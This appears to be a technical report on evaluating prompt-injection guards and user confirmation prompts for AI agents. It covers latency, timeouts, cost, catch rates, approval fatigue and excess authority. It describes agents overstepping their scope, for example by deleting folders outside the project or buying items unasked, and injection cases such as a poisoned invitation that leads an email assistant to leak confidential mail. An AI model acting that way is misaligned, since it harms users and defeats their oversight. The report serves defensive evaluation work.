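The overlap column should state how the evaluator searched. A search for exact copies misses paraphrases, so the true overlap may be higher than the number of matches, even when that number is zero. If the guard's developers haven't published their training data, the entry should be "unknown", not zero. In that case, the safest attacks to use are ones written after the guard's release and never published.

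### Re-testing after deployment

Once the guard is running, nobody knows which of the texts it passes are attacks, and the number of flags is a poor measure of how many it misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 tool outputs with 10 injections, a guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate raises about 109 flags. If its detection rate fell by half, it would raise about 104. Chance alone can move the total by 10 or more, so nobody would notice the drop.

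Reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs isn't efficient either. In the same example, about 9,890 outputs pass and one of them is an attack, so someone who reads 500 has about a 5% chance of finding it. Flagged outputs are quicker to check, but the only attacks among them are the ones the guard caught, so checking them doesn't measure its miss rate.

A more practical routine combines tests with known answers and a targeted search for real misses:

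1. Plant attacks in a copy of the system that can't send anything outside. Use recent tool outputs, after checking them for real injections, and keep the threshold that is in use. Replaying old texts through an unchanged classifier only reproduces the old scores, so each round needs current content and some new attacks.
2. Check a sample of recent flags by hand. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false, so a sudden rise probably means that a tool has changed its format or that users have started a new kind of work.
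3. Look for misses using signals that don't depend on the guard, such as mail to an address the user has never written to, or an action unrelated to the user's request. Then read the tool outputs that came before it.
4. Repeat the full set of tests whenever the guard, its settings or a tool's output format changes. A new agent model also needs new tests of attack success.

Noticing a drop in the detection rate from 90% to 80% takes about 200 independent attacks in each round, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching the drop. A smaller monthly set can still reveal a much larger drop, like Sentinel's on tables.

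The targeted search can prove that the guard misses attacks, but if it finds no misses, the miss rate is still unknown, because the search can't find attacks that trigger none of the signals. The evaluator should add any real misses to the next round's attack set. If the vendor later trains the guard on them, they belong in the row for familiar attacks, and the evaluator needs new attacks to test for attack shift.

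## Measuring delay and computing cost

A guard slows down every task it screens, and most of those tasks contain no attack. The added delay is the difference in completion time with the guard on and off, on the same tasks and the same hardware:

added delay = completion time with the guard − completion time without it

A guard's running time can differ from the delay it adds to a task. After a false block, the agent may try another way to complete the task, which takes extra model calls that the guard's running time doesn't include. A guard that runs alongside the agent's other work may add less delay than its running time.

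An agent's path varies between runs, so the evaluator should run each task several times with the guard on and several times with it off, alternating between the two so that a busy hour on the server affects both. *ADTGuard* (2026) similarly times a guard that checks a model's reply token by token. It runs 20 prompts in five paired repetitions, averages the repetitions for each prompt, and resamples the prompts to get an interval. The guard added about 2.3 ms per token, or 2.4 seconds for a reply of 1,024 tokens.

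Blocked tasks can make a guard look fast, because a task that stops at its first step finishes early. The comparison should therefore cover only tasks that the agent completed both with and without the guard, and the evaluator should report how many tasks were left out. Attacked runs should be reported separately from benign ones, as *AgentSentry* (2026) does. It points out that stopping the agent from following injected instructions can shorten a run even when the defence does extra work.

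### Why an average per check is not enough

The median latency is the time within which half of the checks finish, and the 95th and 99th percentiles are the times within which 95% and 99% finish. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average of 33 ms for its guard, a 95th percentile of 54.7 ms and a 99th of 98.9 ms, so one check in 100 takes about three times the average or longer. With 1,000 queries, the 99th percentile depends on roughly the ten slowest checks.

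Multiplying a guard's average delay per check by the number of checks gives the average delay per task, whether or not slow checks come together. But the average doesn't show how the delay is spread across tasks. Suppose one guard always takes 100 ms, and another takes 50 ms on 99% of checks and 5.05 seconds on the rest. Both average 100 ms, so both add an average of 2 seconds to a task with 20 checks. If the second guard's slow checks are independent, though, it adds only 1 second to 82% of tasks and 6 seconds or more to the other 18%.

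### Twenty checks in a row

OpenAI's injection check runs before and after each tool call, so a task with ten calls needs 20 checks. With gpt-4.1-mini as the judge, the documentation lists a median delay of 1,481 ms per check and a 95th percentile of 2,563 ms. If each check takes the median time and they run one after another, the 20 checks take about 30 seconds.

The average is probably a little higher than the median, because slow checks exceed the median by more than fast ones fall below it. Fitting a log-normal curve, a common model for times with a long upper tail, to both published figures gives an average of about 1.57 seconds per check, or 31 seconds for the task.

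If the 20 checks are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the 95th-percentile delay is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For the 99th percentile, it is 18%. One slow check barely matters here because a second more or less is small compared with 30 seconds, but it matters a great deal if the system gives up on slow checks.

Adding up 95th percentiles doesn't give the 95th percentile of the total. For a task with 20 checks, each with a 95th percentile of 2,563 ms, the sum is 51 seconds, which would be right only if all the checks were slow together. If the checks are independent, the log-normal curve puts the 95th percentile for the whole task at about 35 seconds. Real tasks probably fall between the two, because an overloaded server slows several checks in a row. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives a 95th percentile of 97.4 ms for its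 whole defence, which is exactly the sum of the 95th percentiles of its six components. That figure is probably too high, and timing the whole defence at once would show whether it is.

### Published figures and why they don't rank guards

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026) reports 45 to 57 ms per check for a family of guards, so 20 checks would take about one second. These times can't be compared directly with the delay OpenAI reports for its check, which is about 30 times as long. The SingGuard figures are averages on one A100 data-centre chip that handled one text at a time, with no queue, and each text was a single user query or agent response. OpenAI's figure is a median, and its page gives no hardware, load or input length. OpenAI's judge can also receive up to ten turns of conversation.

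It is also unclear which of OpenAI's settings the figure describes. A later version of OpenAI's page says that the judge's written reasoning is off by default, and that turning it off cuts median latency by 40% on average. But the page's latency table has the same numbers as before for every model it still lists.

Some of the gap is probably real, because SingGuard's fast mode generates no text. On the same chip, the same models took 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when they wrote their reasoning first, roughly 100 times as long as in fast mode. The reasoning improved F1 on the team's own test of user queries by only 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

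*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step. The paper's guard, which gives a verdict and a written reason, took 1.57 seconds to review each step. Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict, took 0.15 seconds on the same chip as the paper's guard.

Delay also depends on load. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs on user requests and final replies, but not on tool outputs. As traffic on one chip rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median delay rose only from 19 to 25 ms, but the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms. In the paper's comparison of candidate models, the chosen model had a median delay of 95 ms. The load test left out network and application time, which may explain part of the difference.

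| Guard | Conditions | Typical time | Slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1-mini | Not stated | Median 1,481 ms | 95th percentile 2,563 ms |
| OpenAI, gpt-4.1 | Not stated | Median 1,742 ms | 95th percentile 2,296 ms |
| *SingGuard-NSFA*, fast mode | One A100, one text at a time | Average 45–57 ms | Not stated |
| *SAFETY SENTRY* | One A40, per agent step | 1,570 ms | Not stated |
| Pal and colleagues | One chip, 50 requests per second | Median 25 ms | 99th percentile 104 ms |

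Even the two OpenAI models can't be clearly ranked, because the smaller one has the lower median but the larger one has the lower 95th percentile.

To rank guards by speed, an evaluator has to run them all on the same texts and the same machine. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* did this for guards that look for harmful content. Each guard received the same 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests that didn't count. All but one ran on the same class of chip, and the other was available only through OpenAI's servers. For an agent, the evaluator should replace the prompts with the agent's own tool outputs and add a second round with realistic traffic, because sending one request at a time doesn't measure queueing delay.

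### What changes the delay and the cost

Long inputs take more computing, especially when a judge rereads the conversation at every check. If each step adds 500 tokens, a judge that rereads everything so far processes 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 105,000 tokens, over 20 checks, compared with 10,000 if it reads only the newest text. A small classifier with a short input limit has to split long documents. The guard described earlier that cuts a 2,000-word document into 402 windows would need about 20 seconds to run them one by one at 50 ms each.

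Batching avoids most of that wait, because a chip can process many windows at once. It also lowers the cost per check when many users share a guard, though each text may have to wait for others to arrive. An agent can't batch the checks on its later tool outputs, because those outputs don't exist yet.

Caching avoids repeated computation. About 93% of the tokens that Uber's guard processes are the same instructions and policy every time, so the system stores the model's intermediate results for them. A system can also store verdicts for identical texts, but it can reuse a judge's verdict only if the user's request is also the same. A speed test that replays the same few texts benefits more from caching than real work does.

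Running a slow check only when a fast one can't decide saves still more. Anthropic's action classifier first gives a one-token answer and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a different system from *AgentSentry*, a judge takes 1.2 seconds per call and a typical task has two actions to check. Sending every action to the judge would add 2.4 seconds per task. Simpler checks settle all but 3.1% of actions, so the average added delay falls to 0.073 seconds per task. That delay falls on a small share of tasks. If each action is referred to the judge independently of the others, about 6% of tasks wait 1.2 seconds or more and the rest wait almost no time.

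A smaller guard model may be only slightly faster and block many more legitimate requests. Pal and colleagues tried one with a median delay of 81 ms, but it approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests. The model they chose took 95 ms and approved at least 99%.

Running the guard in parallel with other work can eliminate the delay it adds. If the guard takes g seconds and the other work takes m, the added delay falls from g to g − m, or to zero if the guard finishes first. With times like those in *SAFETY SENTRY*, a check on a tool output could finish while the agent's model was still generating its next step.

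The risk depends on what the agent may do before the verdict. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, says that input checks run in parallel by default, so the agent may already have run tools when a check triggers. A blocking mode makes the agent wait. For the email assistant, a sensible compromise is to let the model start reading the calendar while the guard checks it, but hold every tool call until the verdict. A flag then wastes only some computing. A sent email can't be recalled, so an attack that the guard detects too late still counts as a success for the attacker.

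All this computing has to be paid for, and the fairest unit is a completed task:

cost per completed task = total cost of all runs / number of tasks completed

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks without a guard at 10 cents each and completes 90, so each completed task costs 11.1 cents. A guard adds 2 cents to each attempt, and its false blocks reduce the number completed to 80. Each completed task now costs 15 cents, a rise of 35%, although the guard raises the cost of each attempt by only 20%.

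The total should include every extra model call, whether by the guard or by an agent that retries. On attacked AgentDojo tasks, *AgentSentry* reports between 7.9 and 16.6 model calls per task for five defences. For a guard on the owner's own hardware, the cost per check also depends on how busy the chip is. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, each check costs about 0.002 cents if the chip handles 50 per second, and 50 times as much if it handles one per second.

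### When the verdict comes too late

Most systems need a timeout, a limit on how long they wait for the guard. Something then has to happen to the unchecked text. If the system lets it through, every injection in it is a miss. If the system stops it, all the harmless text in it is falsely blocked. Let t be the share of checks that time out, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate on the checks that finish. If timeouts are equally common for attacks and harmless texts:

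| Timeout policy | Share of attacks stopped | Share of harmless texts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Let unchecked text through | (1 − t) × d | (1 − t) × f |
| Stop unchecked text | t + (1 − t) × d | t + (1 − t) × f |

With a 90% detection rate, a 1% false-positive rate and timeouts on 2% of checks, a guard model stops 88.2% of attacks if text is let through after a timeout. Blocking the text instead raises the share of harmless texts stopped to almost 3%. In a task with 20 independent checks, where one block ends the task, blocking after timeouts raises the share of harmless tasks blocked from 18% to 45%. An evaluator who leaves out timeouts would report 90% and 1% under either policy.

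A timeout at the 95th percentile is therefore much too short for a long task. For OpenAI's check with gpt-4.1-mini, a limit of 2,563 ms would cut off at least one check in 64% of tasks with 20 checks. Retrying once helps if a brief fault caused the delay, but the retry adds its own delay and does little when the check is slow because the text is long.

Attackers can also make timeouts more likely by planting very long text, so the assumption that attacks and harmless texts time out equally often may fail. They can get past the guard this way if the system lets unchecked text through, but can only disrupt the task if it stops the text. The evaluator should measure timeouts separately on attacks and on harmless texts, and include some long attacks.

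Uber's system rejects prompts over 4,096 tokens without running the guard model, and these make up 2.1% of its traffic. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% in production. If most of the long prompts were legitimate and the rejection blocked them, they alone would put the rate above 1%, so the reported figure can't include them.

Documentation may not specify what a system does after a timeout. For example, OpenAI's description of its default for failed checks doesn't mention timeouts. One can test this directly by delaying the guard's answer and seeing whether the agent proceeds.

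### What to report

Here is an example with invented results for the email assistant:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardware | One A100, in the same data centre as the agent |
| Load | 20 checks per second, with peaks of 50 |
| Input length | Median 300 tokens, 95th percentile 2,400, longest 9,000 |
| Checks per task | Median 14, most 40 |
| Time per check | Median 60 ms, 95th percentile 140 ms, 99th percentile 900 ms |
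| Added delay per completed task | Median 1.1 seconds, 95th percentile 2.6 seconds |
| Timeouts | 0.4% of checks at a limit of 2 seconds; the system stops the text |
| Cost per completed task | 11.1 cents without the guard, 15 cents with it |
| Time waiting for users | Median 40 seconds, in the 3% of tasks that asked |

The timeout rate belongs next to the delay percentiles because a timeout cuts off the slowest checks. With a 2-second timeout, a check that would have taken a minute appears in the log as 2 seconds, or not at all if the log includes only finished checks.

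The time spent waiting for users needs its own row because it can be far longer than all other delays. When an agent built with OpenAI's toolkit needs approval for an action, the run pauses until someone answers. If one task in 100 waits an hour because the user is at lunch, the average time per task rises by 36 seconds. The evaluator should pause the clock for added delay when the question appears and resume it when the user answers.

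## Measuring what users catch when they are asked to confirm

Waiting for a user's answer is worthwhile only if users deny harmful actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask users to approve individual actions as the agent works. An evaluator can treat the user as a second detector. A false approval lets a harmful action proceed, as a guard's miss does, and a false denial stops a legitimate one, as a false block does.

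### Reach and catch rate

Some systems ask the user to confirm when a guard flags something. Others ask before every action of a certain kind, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

If the system asks users to confirm only when the guard raises a flag, they get no chance to catch what the guard misses. For example, if the guard passes a poisoned invitation and the email assistant starts to forward confidential mail, even a careful user can't object. The system can instead ask before every action of a listed kind, such as sending email. This doesn't depend on the guard, so users have a chance to catch its misses. But it also interrupts them for every legitimate email, and it doesn't cover harmful actions of a kind nobody listed.

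Reach, r, is the share of harmful actions that prompt the user. The catch rate, q, is the share of those that the user denies. Then:

share of harmful actions that proceed = 1 − r × q

If the system asks the user to confirm 60% of harmful actions (r = 0.6) and the user denies half of those requests (q = 0.5), the user stops 30% of harmful actions and 70% proceed. A user who denied every harmful request would still stop only 60%. If the system also blocks some harmful actions without asking, the share that proceeds falls by that amount.

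An evaluator needs human participants to measure the catch rate, but can measure reach without them by running attacks, automatically approving every confirmation prompt, and counting the harmful actions that triggered one.

### What an approval rate leaves out

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to prompts after approving many of them. A common piece of evidence for it is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and elsewhere. The figure comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, which gives no period, number of users or breakdown by type of action. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%.

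Neither figure shows how many harmful actions users catch, because most requests are legitimate and a careful user would approve them. For example, two users who each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful, could both approve 93%. One might deny all 10 harmful requests and 60 legitimate ones, while the other denies 70 requests at random and on average catches less than one of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users do object when they have something substantial to read, though they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because it seems unsafe.

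### Testers and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic had a research vendor measure the catch rate in a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

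Anthropic then ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. The testers denied 143 of them (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The published overlap gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is almost no more than the classifier would have stopped alone. The testers denied 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they did worst where a second detector would have been most useful.

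The same counts show that asking the user can undo a correct detection. If the system had asked the testers about each command the classifier flagged, reach would have been 89% and the catch rate 15%, so 87% of the dangerous commands would have gone ahead. Blocking the flagged commands outright would have let 11% through. People might look more carefully at a rare prompt that came with a warning, so the real difference between asking and blocking could be smaller.

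Testers denied about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who answered at least 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic has an interest in auto mode doing well. The results also don't include how often the same testers denied legitimate requests. If they denied 10% of those, a catch rate of 13.6% would mean they could barely tell which requests to deny.

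Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

### Auto mode's error rates

Published error rates for auto mode vary enormously with the actions tested. They also come from different versions of the classifier.

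| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | 7% missed |
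| Calls outside the scope a developer had allowed earlier | 291 | 98% missed |

The 17% miss rate comes from actions that an employee had denied or that someone flagged afterwards. In these cases the agent was trying to help and went too far, so the rate is weak evidence of how the classifier handles injections. The sample has only 52 actions, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

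The classifier's fast first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. Adding the slower second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Neither stage checks file reads or edits inside the user's project, because the system allows those automatically.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure combines attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had held back. Among the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

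The last row comes from *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), which replayed 50 sessions from six developers. Auto mode stopped only six of the 291 calls counted here. In a typical case, an agent had permission to work in one project and then deleted a folder in another. Li and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves and most of these were ordinary file operations. An evaluator therefore has to define "harmful" before quoting a miss rate for either a classifier or a user.

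Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 injection scenarios, each run 10 times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when permission checks were bypassed, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent.

### How much the prompt shows

Users may approve a harmful action because the confirmation prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

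Hossain and colleagues compared four approval interfaces. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them to state the consequence, in this case that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

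Eighty unpaid volunteers took part, 20 for each interface. Each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| Interface | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
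| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

From the first interface to the last, the catch rate rose by 31 percentage points and false denials by only 6, so participants weren't just denying more of everything. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final change, from the log to the statement, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. The statement also didn't help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such actions with each interface.

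The better interfaces took more effort to use. On a standard workload questionnaire, the short description scored 27, while the two fullest interfaces scored 43 and 44. People who answer dozens of prompts a day might not keep up that effort.

The study also assumed that every harmful action reached the user with a correct statement. In a separate test, the software that produces the statements detected 89.2% of violations. If users were never asked about the rest, about 32% of harmful actions would proceed (1 − 0.892 × 0.758), instead of 24%.

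Even with the short description, these volunteers denied 45% of harmful actions, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The volunteers' only task was to review requests, half of which were harmful. The testers were coding and saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, which is closer to real use.

### Letting users set rules in advance

Users can also decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond its assigned tasks. No attacker prompted these seven actions.

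The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model let eight safe actions through and asked the user about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information. The reach and catch rates below were calculated from the published counts.

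| Design | Prompts per session | Total time | Reach | Catch rate | Overreach that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 18.0 | 142 s | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 120 s | 100% | 54% | 46% |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 129 s | 81% | 33% | 60% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. Users set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked another 31.

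Yan couldn't establish why the catch rate was so low. People with strict preferences may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count of prompts, but that doesn't explain why more overreach went ahead in total. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the first group was statistically reliable. Some people in the rules group joined later and weren't randomly assigned, but the result was similar without them.

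Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. When the assistant asked to call the airport to confirm a flight, 98 of 109 people said yes, and many were probably glad of the help. But users also approved 24 of 56 actions they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Asking participants about their preferences before the test helps separate unwanted actions from those that only went beyond the instructions.

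Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the difference in protection.

### Why people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time.

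Interviewees blamed their inattention on familiarity, the number of requests and deadlines. One said of the agent, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Some also relied on a sandbox to limit the damage. In the survey, however, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The volunteers were describing their own behaviour, so they were probably less careful than they said.

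Public reports of damage point to two problems with user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports of coding agents that destroyed or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, which reduces reach. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action, which reduces the catch rate. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

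These counts can't show how often review fails, because people rarely post about a harmful action they denied. They do suggest that testing users only on the prompts they receive would miss much of the problem. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. If harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions, reach is at most 75%.

### What to measure

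The best test hides a few harmful requests among the prompts of ordinary work and prevents them from having any effect. For the email assistant, participants might handle a realistic inbox for an hour, and one of the prompts would ask to send a confidential attachment to an outsider. The evaluator should record:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Prompts per task | Median and maximum, with the settings people actually use |
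| Unsafe approvals | Share of harmful requests approved, for each type of harm |
| Legitimate denials | Share of legitimate requests denied |
| Decision time | Median and 95th percentile, separately for harmful and legitimate requests |
| Change over a session | Unsafe approvals early and late in the session |
| Understanding | Share of people who can say what the action would do, such as what would leave the mailbox and who would receive it |

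Evaluations have to report unsafe approvals together with denials of legitimate actions, because a user who denies everything never approves anything unsafe. Decision time is harder to interpret. In the comparison of interfaces, the fastest decisions were the worst, but people who saw the statement of the consequence were quicker and more accurate than people who saw the log.

To measure change over a session, the evaluator should give everyone the same number of prompts and randomly choose where the harmful one appears. Otherwise, people who work through prompts quickly will make up more of the late results. The question about understanding should come after the decision, and preferably after the last harmful request, because participants learn from it what to look for.

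Showing each person one harmful request is realistic but requires many people. With 200 participants and a catch rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 percentage points either side. Showing each person six harmful requests gives more data, but each person's answers are correlated, and people soon learn to expect attacks.

### Asking less often

Prompts take time, people seem to catch less as prompts accumulate, and some users respond by turning them off. These are reasons to use fewer prompts, but removing prompts can also reduce reach. If reach falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the catch rate has to rise by half, for example from 20% to 30%, to stop as many harmful actions as before.

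There is little evidence that the catch rate would rise that much. In Yan's study, the model that decided when to ask cut prompts from 18 to 10 without losing any reach. Users then spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but their catch rate was no higher. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter, so a test over several days could produce a different result.

Each way of reducing prompts also brings its own risk:

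- A lasting permission, such as "always allow", removes the prompts for later harmful uses of the same tool as well as the harmless ones.
- A sandbox can let actions run without asking, but it doesn't protect the files inside it. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes also block legitimate work, and that repeated offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox lead users to disable it.
- A classifier that decides when to ask, or decides in the user's place, lets its misses through without anyone seeing them.
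- A system that learns from past approvals may learn from fatigue. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants.

ConLeash, introduced in *Options, Not Clicks*, is designed to reduce the first risk by offering narrower permissions, such as allowing searches only within one folder. It asks again when the agent goes beyond what the user allowed. Li and colleagues had 16 people each do three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls needed no prompt. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

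Those results show that people will use narrower permissions, but not that they deny more harmful actions. Before the test, only 3 of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of the prompts. Someone with that habit could widen a ConLeash permission just as quickly. Harmful actions within the permitted folder also don't trigger a prompt.

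Zhong and colleagues built a file system that replaces most confirmation prompts with one review at the end of the task. It holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks during the task only before sensitive access, such as reading a private key. Agents using it completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same as without it, and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 other tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the damage was still among the changes in the final review, where a tired user might accept it. The approach works only for changes the system can hold back. An email assistant could save its drafts for one review at the end of the day, but it would have to ask sooner about anything urgent.

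## Measuring how much authority a confirmation gives the agent

A user who approves one email may also be letting the agent send others without asking. Suppose an email assistant asks to send the day's schedule to the user's boss, and the confirmation prompt has two buttons, "allow" and "do not ask again for email". Both buttons send the schedule, but if the user clicks the second, malicious instructions in an invitation next week could lead the assistant to send confidential mail to a stranger without asking the user.

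An agent's authority is the set of actions it can carry out without asking again. Authority escalation occurs when a confirmation adds actions that the user did not mean to allow or the task did not need. It makes the system more likely to permit a harmful action if the agent follows an injection.

### Excess authority

Let A be the agent's authority before the approval, A′ its authority afterwards, and N the set of actions the task needs. Excess authority is whatever lies in A′ but in neither A nor N:

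excess authority = A′ \ (A ∪ N)

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, and the backslash removes one set from another. The formula removes A because the confirmation didn't add those actions, and it removes N because the task requires them.

Nobody can list every action an agent might take, so the evaluator tries a fixed list of test actions before and after the approval. Here is an invented result for 20 test actions and the button "do not ask again for email":

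| Test actions | Number | Before approval | After approval | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail or the calendar | 5 | Runs | Runs | 0 |
| Email today's schedule to the boss | 1 | Asks | Runs | 0 |
| Email the boss something else | 2 | Asks | Runs | 2 |
| Email a colleague | 4 | Asks | Runs | 4 |
| Email someone outside the company | 5 | Asks | Runs | 5 |
| Delete an event or change a mailbox setting | 3 | Asks | Asks | 0 |

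The approval newly permits 12 of the 20 actions. The task needed one of those, so the other 11 are excess. Approving only the one email would have left no excess actions, and approving all emails to the boss would have left two.

The count depends on which actions are on the list. If the evaluator added ten more emails to outsiders to the list, the excess would rise from 11 to 21 with no change in the system. Comparisons between approval options must therefore use the same list, and the report should show which actions are excess. The five emails to outsiders matter most here because they could leak confidential mail.

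An approval can also be too narrow. If the task is to send the schedule to three people and the approval covers only one of them, two needed emails are missing from A′, and the user will get two more prompts. The evaluator should count these missing actions too, because otherwise an approval that permits nothing would get a perfect result.

Excess authority measures only what the confirmation added. A browser agent in a signed-in account may already be able to do everything the user can, so a confirmation adds nothing to A. The excess is then zero, even though the agent has far more authority than it needs. Reporting the actions in A but not in N reveals this unneeded authority.

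Testing actions one at a time also misses harmful combinations. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, copying rows into a file and sending a file to the auditor might each be acceptable, but together they do what the user ruled out. The test list should include some short sequences of actions.

Finally, the user may have meant to allow more than the task needed. Someone who clicks "do not ask again for email" may want the assistant to handle all mail to colleagues. In a study with human participants, the evaluator can ask them beforehand which test actions they would allow, then also calculate the excess with those actions in place of N.

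Measuring what else an approval permits leaves three other questions open:

- Does the action that runs match the one the user saw?
- How long does the approval last?
- Did the user give it, or did the agent?

An approval can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a system might tie an approval to one exact email and discard it after use, yet let the agent press the approval button.

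### Binding an approval to the action shown

Approval binding means that the system ties an approval to the full details of one action and refuses to run anything else under it. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, makes this part of a property called consent integrity. The property also requires the system to produce the confirmation prompt from the real action instead of the agent's description, include every fact that matters for security, and use a display that the agent can't alter or answer.

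Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that meets similar requirements:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway on a separate computer, which the agent can't control.
2. The gateway writes the call in a standard form with every argument, and computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. The user's phone shows a card that the gateway produced from this record. The agent's own explanation appears in a box marked as untrusted.
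4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest with a passkey, a credential that the agent can't use.
5. The gateway runs its stored copy of the call, once. If the agent submits different details, the gateway refuses.

Kodathala and colleagues compared this gateway with weaker designs, using a simulated user who reads the main details of each card and sometimes misses a change. When an approval covered a whole run or session, attacks succeeded every time they changed the action afterwards, reused the approval or applied it to a new recipient. None of these attacks succeeded against the gateway. The gateway uses ordinary software to compare every detail, so this result is expected and mostly confirms that the software works.

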